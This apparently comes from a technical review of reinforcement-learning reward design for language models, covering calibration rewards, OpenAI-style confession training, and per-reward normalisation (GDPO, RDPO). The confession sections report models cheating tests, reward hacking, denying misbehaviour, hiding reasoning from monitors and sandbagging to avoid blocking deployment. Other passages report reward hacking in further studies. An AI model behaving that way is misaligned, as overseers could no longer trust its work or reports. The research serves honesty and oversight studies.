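| Training | AIME 2024 | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
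|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, confidence from token probabilities | 42.5% | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 40.0% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate credit | not given | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLCR sacrifices accuracy for calibration, but its average accuracy is only 0.9 points lower than that of GRPO with stated confidence. RLCR scored higher than that baseline on three of the five tests and lower on the two hardest, AIME 2024 and 2025. Accuracy also fell on LiveCodeBench v5, a hard programming test, from 32.0% to 26.7%, whereas DCPO scored 31.4%. The concentration of losses on hard problems is consistent with the weak incentive at low confidence, although the AIME figures are noisy because each test has only 30 problems.

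The last row of the table is the best evidence for separate credit, since removing separate credit lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE. However, that version was much worse calibrated than RLCR, which doesn't separate credit either, so part of the problem may lie in DCPO's reward. The reward uses absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 60% of answers to a question are right, the policy can't tell which, and the target gives equal weight to the verdict and the group's accuracy. The targets are then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, and the single confidence that minimizes the expected absolute error is 0.8, although the true chance of being right is 0.6.

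Damani and colleagues had also tried separate credit, with less success. They took a model already trained on correctness and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08 and the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect the correctness-trained model was a poor starting point. DCPO trains both parts together from the beginning, which may be why it did better.

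Ma and colleagues also prove that for an overconfident model, the update that raises accuracy and the one that improves calibration point in partly opposite directions. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem, which is about the policy with the highest reward, not the updates that lead to it. Ma and colleagues' proof also uses the average confidence for a prompt, whereas RLCR scores each response.

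### Confidence that hardly varies

Separate credit doesn't help if the policy never samples a low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three recent models before training and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't improve. The policy had shifted between a few high values to match its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

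The policy gradient explains why this persists. If the policy states confidence value i with probability πᵢ, the expected push on that value is πᵢ times the difference between its expected reward and the average. For a value with a probability of 0.1%, the push is only a thousandth of that difference, even if its expected reward is high. Damani and colleagues' main model did use the whole range of confidence values. It started from a base model and was trained on questions with missing evidence, so the starting model and the data both seem to matter.

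Wang, Luo and colleagues add a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They set the target confidence for each response by averaging its correctness (1 or 0) with the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question. If the success rate is 40%, right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the average target across all attempts is still 0.4. They train on equal numbers of responses for every target value, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning only from correct responses. They report better calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods, at comparable accuracy.

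This kind of warm-up stage can have side effects. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 before training it on maths. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

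Other researchers have changed where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence stated during the reasoning, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the stated number with a differentiable readout. Adding more calibration rewards can make training unstable again. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), standard training on several such rewards often produced gibberish, even after an extensive search for better settings, so the researchers added a penalty for gibberish.

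### Confessions

A confidence score covers one kind of honesty, on questions with a checkable answer, and can't show that a program passes its tests by a trick. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a broader report. After the model answers, it is prompted with a system message to list the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and name any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are covered.

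OpenAI applies this score only to the report. The answer keeps its usual reward for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on, whatever the model admits afterwards. This works like the two-part update above, with the report in place of the confidence.

Keeping the rewards for the answer and the report separate prevents two bad incentives. The first is to deny cheating. Suppose a model has earned 1 point for a program that cheats, and earns another if its report convinces a judge. An honest admission does so 90% of the time and a denial 50% of the time. With separate rewards, admitting earns 1.9 points on average and denying earns 1.5. If the model lost its point for the answer by admitting, it would average 0.9 for admitting and still 1.5 for denying. Penalising a model for what a monitor sees in its reasoning can teach concealment in the same way. The second incentive would arise if the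 reward for the report also reinforced the answer, because the policy could then learn to write answers that are easy to report on, including obvious failures.

The judge can read the answer but has no label for whether it followed the instructions, so a convincing lie can still earn a reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the truth is usually easier to defend. On a hard programming problem, a policy may have a 10% chance of solving the task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Once the policy has cheated, its confession can show the judge how, and checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. Honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts a true confession more often than a false denial. This is an empirical assumption, and it looks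 weakest where the model doesn't know that it failed.

### What the confession experiments found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to make it cheat, scheme, hallucinate or break instructions. On average across these tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Taken literally, that is a share of all responses, so if the model misbehaved in 20% of them, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says that most failures to confess came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not detected.

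One experiment used the same weak judge for the task reward and the confession reward. The task was to write text with set sentence lengths, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words, and the judge counted badly. The policy learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became less accurate at spotting failures. Meanwhile, the confessions improved until the policy admitted nearly every failure, even though the weak judge scored them too. This supports the argument that a true confession is easier to check than the answer. However, a policy that cheats more deliberately may also recognise its cheating more easily. The experiment did not include a run with the same task reward and no confession reward, which would show how much of the improvement came from this effect.

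Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. When the model had behaved well, it mostly said so even before training. When it had misbehaved, it had often been unsure before training, but afterwards it was much more likely to name the misbehaviour as a failed objective. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. The researchers regard these as borderline cases, although a developer would most want to know the motive.

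They also gave a monitor the confession, the model's written reasoning, or both. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. The datasets were not ideal for this comparison because many measured the influence of a hint rather than wrongdoing. A confession covers only the questions in its format, so it can miss a problem nobody thought to ask about. However, OpenAI found that confessions worked even when the model had answered without written reasoning.

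The judge doesn't need correct labels, so developers could train confessions on every task they already use for reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls its experiments, which used little computation and data, a proof of concept. It also stresses that confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it.

### Separate rewards, shared parameters

Confessions and DCPO both divide the reward, but in each, the same parameters produce the answer and the report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training on confessions could therefore still affect the answers. It trains the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and switches the adapter off while the main model answers, so training the adapter cannot change the answers.

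In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to admit factual mistakes, then questioned them about hidden objectives. This detected the objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the model without that fine-tuning, which lied. *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, describes a side effect. In half of the training conversations, the model's first answer is a lie, which it then admits. After training on these conversations, the model makes more factual mistakes on similar questions, probably because it learns to copy the lies as well as the admissions. Training only on the admissions would remove that cause, but it could still make the answers somewhat less accurate because the same parameters produce both.

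## Accuracy and length: normalising each reward separately

Confessions and DCPO apply each reward to its own part of a response. Correctness and length rewards can't be separated this way, because both depend on the whole response. *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, applies both rewards to every token but rescales each one separately before adding them.

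### Rescaling first and adding afterwards

Suppose GRPO samples two rollouts per prompt, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for length. On one prompt the totals are 0 and 1, and on another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 on both prompts, because it divides by the standard deviation, which is proportional to the gap between the two totals. (These figures and the examples below use G − 1 when computing the standard deviation.) Liu and colleagues argue that the second prompt should have more influence, since its better rollout earned both rewards.

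GDPO computes the advantage in three steps. It first standardises each reward k within the group of rollouts for a prompt:

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

It then adds the results, using the developer's weights:

$$A_{\text{sum}}=w_1A_1+\dots+w_nA_n$$

Finally, it standardises these sums across the whole batch of prompts:

$$\hat A=\frac{A_{\text{sum}}-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}})}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}})+\epsilon}$$

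On the first prompt, only one reward differs between the rollouts, so the sums are −0.71 and 0.71. On the second, both rewards differ, so the sums are −1.41 and 1.41. The last step subtracts the batch mean, which is already zero, and divides every sum by the same number, so it keeps this two-to-one ratio. It also stops the update from growing with the number of rewards. When Liu and colleagues left it out, some runs failed to converge.

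Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also separate the two prompts, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues say that this helps only a little in larger groups. They count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces many more than GRPO does with or without the division. But a larger count doesn't imply a better signal, since adding random noise to the rewards would also raise the count.

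One of Liu and colleagues' examples is also mistaken. Three rollouts each total one point, the first two from one reward and the third from the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would not. But the standardised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so with equal weights GDPO's scores also sum to zero for each rollout.

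### The weights hidden in a sum

A derivation by Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, explains better what GDPO changes. Within one group, any reward can be written as

$$r_k=\mu_k+\sigma_k z_k$$

where μ_k is its mean, σ_k its standard deviation and z_k the standardised score. Adding the rewards gives the sum of the means plus the sum of the σ_k z_k. GRPO subtracts the mean of the totals, which removes the first part, and divides by their standard deviation s:

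$$A_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{1}{s}\sum_k\sigma_k z_k\qquad\qquad A_{\text{sum}}=\sum_k z_k$$

The second formula is GDPO's sum with equal weights. GRPO therefore weights each reward by its standard deviation in the group, whether or not the developer intended this. If the standard deviation is 2 for a reward model's scores and 0.5 for a verifier's verdicts, GRPO gives the scores four times as much weight as the verdicts. If the standard deviations are equal, the two methods differ within a group only by a constant factor.

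For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation depends on the share p of rollouts that pass, and is roughly

$$\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The standard deviation σ of the accuracy reward is largest when half the rollouts in a group pass, and it shrinks towards zero when nearly all pass or nearly all fail. Passing is worth one point in every group under GRPO but 1/σ under GDPO, so GDPO gives passing more weight the further the group's pass rate is from half.

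### A correct answer with a formatting slip

In the following test, 8 of 16 rollouts are correct and 15 are well formatted. The badly formatted one is correct. The GDPO figures are the sums before the batch step, which would not change their ratios. In the last column, the format reward counts only for correct answers.

| Rollout | Number | Total reward | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO, gated format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
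| Correct, well formatted | 7 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 2.07 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 | 0.11 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 8 | 1 | −0.85 | −0.72 | −1.82 |

GRPO gives the correct but badly formatted answer the same advantage as a wrong one. GDPO gives it a much lower advantage, −2.78 compared with −0.72 for each wrong answer. The rollout gains 0.97 for correctness but loses 3.75 because it is the only one of 16 to fail on format. It accounts for 16% of the group's total advantage, ignoring signs. Bai and colleagues measured this concentration in real training and found that, with GDPO, a few rollouts often determine most of the update for a prompt. They propose a different kind of normalisation to address this.

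A weight below 0.48 on the format reward would put the correct answer back above the wrong ones in this group, but the threshold changes with the pass rates. Gating works without such tuning and gives the correct answer a small positive advantage.

Separate normalisation amplifies whatever is rare in the group, which can also help when the policy has just found its first correct answer to a hard problem. Suppose only one of 16 rollouts is correct, it is badly formatted, and eight of the wrong ones are well formatted. GRPO gives the correct answer and the well-formatted wrong ones the same advantage, 0.85. GDPO gives the correct answer 2.78 and the well-formatted wrong ones 0.72. The amplification is harmful when the policy has almost mastered the format.

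The small constant in GDPO's denominator prevents a division by zero when all the rollouts pass. When 15 of 16 pass, the standard deviation is 0.25, and adding about a millionth to it makes no practical difference. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, nevertheless states that the constant stabilises a reward that barely varies, such as format.

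### Tool calling, and a format that one policy never learned

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, where a model has to answer a request by calling outside programs with the right inputs. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and depends on the tool names, parameter names and values supplied. The format reward is 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for this task.

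| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did best on both measures, although its lead in format on the larger model was only 0.6 points. Surprisingly, without the division by the standard deviation (third row), the policy reached about the same correctness reward as with GDPO but didn't learn the format at all.

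Dropping the division changes the balance between groups, but not the balance between rewards within a group. If four rollouts are equally correct and two have the right format, their advantages are ±0.5. If all four have the same format score, but two score 3 for correctness and two score −3, their advantages are ±3. The division would make the advantages ±0.87 in both groups. Dropping it can leave groups whose rollouts differ only in format with as little as a sixth of the influence of the others.

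The weaker signal may have contributed to the failure, but it doesn't explain why the share of correct formats fell from 4.7% to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the division can make training unstable. DeepSeek-V3.2 and HARMO also omit the division and report no such failure, so the difference in range between the two rewards may have caused it instead. Rescaling the correctness reward to run from 0 to 1 and repeating the experiment would test this.

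### Shorter solutions to maths problems

The maths experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The models trained for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. A response earned one point for a correct answer and one point, whether or not it was correct, for using at most 4,000 tokens.

In this experiment, GRPO partly collapsed on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with correctness declining after about 400 steps. Under GDPO, correctness also dropped early, but then kept rising while the longest responses kept getting shorter. The table gives averages over five maths tests; "over-long" means more than 4,000 tokens.

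| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over-long, untrained | Over-long, GRPO | Over-long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.8% | 54.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% | 33.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Both methods made responses much shorter with little or no loss of average accuracy. GDPO's accuracy is 3.2 points higher than GRPO's on the smallest model but at most half a point higher on the others. If the tested models came from the last step, part of the larger gap reflects GRPO's late decline, and stopping GRPO at step 400 might have narrowed it. The length limit reduced accuracy most on AIME 2024, the hardest of the five tests. Scores on it fell slightly after GDPO training for both DeepSeek models (from 29.8% to 29.4%, and from 55.4%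 to 53.1%) and much more for Qwen (from 63.7% to 56.9%).

GDPO's better control of length is what we would expect from the hidden weights. Once almost every response is within the limit, a single over-long response in a group of 16 gets a normalised length reward of −3.75, whether or not it is correct. GDPO may therefore keep responses shorter simply because it puts more weight on length at this stage. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by raising GRPO's length weight above 1, but they only lowered it.

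### Why lowering the length weight did so little

A developer who cares more about accuracy than brevity would normally reduce the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 with DeepSeek-R1-7B, then repeated the experiment with a gated reward, which credits brevity only when the answer is correct. Each table cell shows accuracy on AIME, then the share of over-long responses. The untrained model's figures are 55.4% and 85.6%.

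| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without the gate, the share of over-long responses clearly increased only at a weight of 0.25, and it stayed below 5%. Liu and colleagues explain that the length reward is much easier to earn, so the policy optimises for it at almost any weight.

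Expected rewards make this more precise. Let p_S be the chance that a response within the limit is correct, p_L the chance that an over-long one is, and w the weight on length. A short response earns p_S + w on average and a long one earns p_L, so brevity pays whenever

$$w>p_L-p_S$$

The weight therefore has to compete only with the accuracy that extra length buys, which is often small. With the gate, a short response earns (1 + w)p_S, and brevity pays when

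$$w>\frac{p_L}{p_S}-1$$

Two invented problems show the difference at w = 1. On the easy problem, a short response is correct 90% of the time and a long one 95%. On the hard problem, the figures are 10% and 25%.

| Problem | Length reward | Short response earns | Long response earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Ungated | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Hard | Ungated | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| Easy | Gated | 1.80 | 0.95 |
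| Hard | Gated | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Without the gate, the policy earns more reward by giving short answers to both problems, even though it loses more than half its correct answers on the hard one. Reducing the weight to 0.25 would not change that. With the gate, it earns more reward by writing a long answer to the hard problem and a short answer to the easy one. GRPO and GDPO rescale the rewards, so the thresholds are approximate.

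The results fit this account. Gating at a weight of 1 raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of over-long responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On the easier MATH test, accuracy stayed at 93.9% and the share of over-long responses rose only to 1.4%. AIME has just 30 problems, so a gain of 4.6 points amounts to fewer than two problems, but average accuracy over the five tests also rose, from 68.8% to 70.4%.

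Liu and colleagues say that the weight works more predictably once the reward is gated. This is true of GRPO, but with GDPO the share of over-long responses on AIME rose from 12.3% to 31.9% when the weight was lowered from 1 to 0.75, then hardly changed at lower weights. Accuracy on AIME did not improve.

GDPO still outperformed GRPO after gating. At a weight of 1, GDPO averaged 70.4% on the five tests with 4.9% of responses over-long, compared with 68.3% and 10.7% for GRPO. At the lower weights, GDPO's accuracy was only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 raised GRPO's accuracy to 70.4%, about as much as switching to GDPO at a weight of 1, but 17.1% of GRPO's responses were then over-long.

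### A third reward for code

For programming, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 problems. The first reward was the share of test cases the program passed, and the second was a length reward that counted only if the program passed them all. Some runs added a third reward, which gave one point to any program that compiled and ran without errors. The figures below are averages over four test sets.

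| Training | Test cases passed | Over-long | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO's test-case pass rate was 2.5 points higher than GRPO's at the same length. Adding the third reward reduced errors under both methods, but it raised GRPO's pass rate by a point and lowered GDPO's by 1.4 points, leaving the two equal. The third reward was not gated, so a program earned it for running without errors even if it failed every test. Most programs earned it, and separate normalisation amplifies a reward that most rollouts earn. This may be why the third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate, but a single run per method isn't enough to be sure.

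In all three tasks, Liu and colleagues compare two ways of mixing the rewards and never train on correctness alone. The results therefore can't show how much the format, length and error rewards raised or lowered accuracy.

### Comparisons by other researchers

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* trains a policy for each reward and uses GRPO on summed rewards and GDPO as baselines. Bai and colleagues compared the same two baselines on a small internal model from the Chinese company Meituan. They partly gated their rewards before applying either method.

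| Source | Test | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* | Science questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| | Science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| | Science questions, Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 68.0 |
| | Tool calling, correct format | 64.4 | 93.8 |
| | Tool calling, accuracy | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| | Helpfulness and safety, Alpaca prompts | 3.26 | 3.20 |
| Bai and colleagues | IFEval, instruction following | 76.5 | 78.6 |
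| | AIME 2024 | 60.2 | 58.5 |
| | ArenaHard, creative writing | 26.1 | 24.0 |
| | FullStackBench, programming | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| | HumanEval+, programming | 82.9 | 83.5 |

The science scores combine accuracy with correct format. GDPO was clearly ahead on one of the three models and level or slightly behind on the other two. On Meituan's model, GDPO won three of seven tests, lost three and tied one. GDPO's only large win in the table is on tool-call format. For helpfulness and safety, where reward models supplied both scores, the methods were nearly tied on all three sets of prompts. The derivation predicts a near tie whenever two rewards vary by similar amounts.

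*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* may not have tested GDPO exactly as Liu and colleagues defined it. The paper's formula standardises the final sum within each group instead of across the batch. In the two-rollout example, this would turn ±1.41 back into ±0.71 and erase the difference between the prompts, though it would keep the equal weighting of the rewards. If the code follows the formula, the results are better evidence about the weighting than about the number of distinct advantages.

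The same paper trained tool-calling policies on one, two and three rewards, adding format and then length to correctness. As the number of rewards grew, correctness clearly dropped with GDPO and stayed fairly stable with GRPO, but GRPO learned format and length much less well. This agrees with the coding results. GDPO gives each added reward a full share of the update, which improves performance on that reward but leaves a smaller share for correctness.

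Three studies of other kinds of training favour GDPO more strongly. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) trained models on maths without reference answers. One reward, between 0 and 1, was the share of rollouts that agreed with a response's answer. The other measured the model's certainty about each token and had a much larger scale. Adding the rewards before normalising hurt accuracy and gave the certainty reward roughly ten times the influence of the other. Normalising separately fixed that imbalance, but the policy still degenerated around step 240 until the researchers penalised the tokens most responsible for the loss of variety. A large difference in scale is the easiest case for GDPO, and a suitable fixed weight might have helped too.

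In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images. The three rewards, each between 0 and 1, measured how much of a caption was accurate, how much of a reference caption it covered and how well it was written. Training with separate normalisation raised the model's score on DCScore, which tests whether captions are accurate and complete, from 43.3 to 52.0. With plain GRPO, the score fell to 38.0 and the captions became shorter. A policy can raise the accuracy reward by describing less, so plain GRPO may have put too much weight on that reward.

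*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained diffusion language models, which can produce several tokens at once, with rewards for correctness and speed. Normalising the two rewards separately made training faster and smoother, but this was measured by total training reward, which can rise through speed alone. Hu and colleagues also found that groups with no correct answer led to reward hacking, because the answers in them differed only in speed. They discarded these groups, along with groups whose speeds were too similar. Without this filter, training eventually collapsed, even with separate normalisation.

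*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a paper on image generation, provides one of the few comparisons with training on a single reward. A model trained with GDPO on faithfulness to the prompt and on human preference improved on both. It gained more in faithfulness than a model trained on faithfulness alone for the same number of steps. Training on either reward alone lowered the score on the other.

### Length limits with a lower bound

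The length rewards above set only a maximum, which suits models that reason for too long. Captions can also be too short, so Ye, Saveris and colleagues counted the reward for good writing only if a caption was between half and twice the length of the reference. The table shows the results of other rules. CapArena compares captions by overall preference, and higher scores are better.

| Length rule | DCScore | CapArena | Average length |
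|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 43.3 | −34.0 | 131 |
| None | 39.0 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Penalty that grows with the deviation | 52.7 | −33.0 | 90 |
| At most 3 times the reference | 39.4 | −31.0 | 80 |
| Between 0.5 and 2 times | 52.0 | −19.0 | 203 |
| Between 0.5 and 4 times | 55.4 | −54.0 | 322 |

Without a lower bound on length, the policy wrote short captions that avoided mistakes by leaving things out. When the upper bound was loose, it wrote long captions that scored well for content but judges liked much less. The best limits depend on which measure matters most. Small differences on CapArena mean little, since the researchers report scores of both −19.0 and −12.0 for what appears to be the same configuration.

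### An earlier proposal and a later warning

*MO-GRPO* (2025) had proposed a form of separate normalisation a few months earlier. It reweights rewards automatically by their variances so that each contributes evenly to the update. It outperformed GRPO in experiments on bandits (simple choice problems), translation from English into Japanese and Chinese, and instruction following. According to the paper, GRPO is vulnerable to reward hacking because it improves one objective while worsening the others. By the distinction in the opening section, this is one reward displacing another, which the hidden weights would produce even if every reward were accurate.

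*CorrGRPO* (2026) instead adjusts the advantages for the correlations between rewards. This adjustment multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number when applied to GDPO's last step, so the paper claims that the two methods are compatible but that combining them does not always help.

The sharpest criticism comes from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs. It reports four attempts with GDPO or its variants, none of which beat a baseline with a single gated reward. Plain GDPO with five rewards failed, which the collection attributes to separate normalisation diluting the correctness signal. It recommends leaving correctness ungated and making every other reward depend on it.

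The calculation with 16 rollouts and the gated length reward both support that advice. The four runs are weaker evidence. One crashed or became unstable, and another, which used gated rewards, ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning anything. That run may have failed because gating alone can't make up for poorly chosen rewards, or because the code had a fault. Liu and colleagues successfully trained policies with a gated length reward, but they combined only two or three rewards.

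## Four tasks and correlated rewards: LongCat-Flash

GDPO gives each reward an equal share of the update, even when two of them measure nearly the same thing. If a rubric and a reward model both score well-organised essays higher, adding their normalised scores counts good organisation twice. Bai and colleagues at Meituan tried to remove this overlap with Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO). It normalises each reward differently from GDPO, then removes the correlation between the rewards before adding them.

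The post-training of LongCat-Flash, Meituan's large language model, used RDPO. According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the model has 560 billion parameters and activates about 27 billion of them at a time.

### The rewards and their gates

A single training run mixes four tasks, and each task has its own set of rewards.

| Task | Main reward | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | Correct final answer | Length |
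| Programming | Code passes its checks | Length |
| Instruction following | Program checks the stated constraints | Rubric |
| General writing | Rubric | Reward model, length |

The rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria met, with a veto if the response fails any essential criterion. The length reward compares a response with the average length of the starting model's successful answers to the same prompt. Responses up to that length get a reward of 1. Beyond it, the reward falls quadratically, so a small overrun reduces it only slightly. Hard problems therefore get a longer allowance than easy ones, whereas Liu and colleagues' maths experiments used a fixed 4,000-token limit.

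Gates stop the secondary rewards from making up for a failure on the main one. On the writing task, if the rubric reward is below 0.5, the reward model's score is capped at the rubric reward. A response with 0.4 on the rubric and 0.9 from the reward model gets 0.4 for each. The length reward has a similar cap, so a wrong maths answer earns nothing for being short. Bai and colleagues also describe a length gate for instruction following, although that task has no length reward.

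These gates create some of the correlation that RDPO then removes. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, work out the size of this effect for two pass-or-fail rewards. If a share p of responses earns the main reward and a share q earns both, the correlation is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}$$

Suppose half of the maths answers are right, and 80% of both the right and the wrong ones are short enough. The two rewards are uncorrelated without a gate, but with the gate, p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, so the correlation is 0.82.

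The quality of the main reward also depends on the reference answers. For the synthetic maths problems in its 2025 training data, Meituan had several language models answer each problem, kept the most consistent answer, and then had a trained reward model check the reasoning. If the RDPO run used the same problems, its verifier would mark a correct solution wrong whenever the answer Meituan kept was wrong. The four tasks don't include safety, for which the 2025 report describes training on example responses, using a policy based on Mu and colleagues' rules for refusals.

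### Quantile normalisation

To stop one unusual rollout from dominating the update, RDPO replaces GDPO's standardisation with Magnitude-Aware Quantile normalisation. The method starts by sorting the group's scores from lowest to highest and computing a compressed gap between neighbours:

$$\text{gap}_j=\log\left(1+\frac{|r_{j+1}-r_j|}{\beta\,\sigma_{\text{global}}}\right)$$

Here σ_global is the interquartile range of that reward over the whole batch (the width of the middle half of the scores), and β sets the strength of the compression. The logarithm shrinks large gaps much more than small ones. The method divides each gap by the sum of the gaps and uses these shares to space the rollouts between a lowest and a highest position. It then converts each position u to an advantage with the inverse normal function Φ⁻¹(u), the value below which a fraction u of a standard normal distribution lies.

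Suppose a reward model scores five responses 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.96, and βσ_global is 0.1. Bai and colleagues do not say where the end positions lie. They can't be 0 and 1, because Φ⁻¹ is infinite there, so this example uses 0.1 and 0.9, which are half of one response's share (0.2) from each end of the range.

| Score | Compressed gap to next | Share of all gaps | Position | Quantile advantage | Standardised advantage |
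|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 8.5% | 0.10 | −1.28 | −0.60 |
| 0.52 | 0.18 | 8.5% | 0.17 | −0.96 | −0.50 |
| 0.54 | 0.18 | 8.5% | 0.24 | −0.72 | −0.39 |
| 0.56 | 1.61 | 74.6% | 0.30 | −0.52 | −0.29 |
| 0.96 | | | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.78 |

With standardisation, the outlier accounts for half of the group's total absolute advantage. With quantile normalisation, it accounts for 27%, and the differences among the other four responses are larger. A plain ranking would not reflect how far the top score is above the rest.

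The effect is greater for pass-or-fail rewards. If 15 of 16 rollouts pass, there is only one gap, so every passing rollout goes to the top position and the failing one to the bottom. With end positions of 1/32 and 31/32, each passing rollout gets an advantage of 1.86 and the failing one gets −1.86, compared with 0.25 and −3.75 under standardisation. The failing rollout therefore accounts for a sixteenth of the total absolute advantage, instead of half.

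The drawback of this evenness is that the advantages in the group no longer sum to zero. Subtracting the group's mean would make them do so, but the failing rollout would again receive half of the total, since it would have to balance all the others. RDPO, as Bai and colleagues write it, instead subtracts one mean for the whole batch at the end. On an easy prompt, training therefore raises the probability of nearly every response it samples. For a pass-or-fail reward, the average update still points in the right direction, but individual updates are noisier. A baseline for each prompt is meant to reduce this noise.

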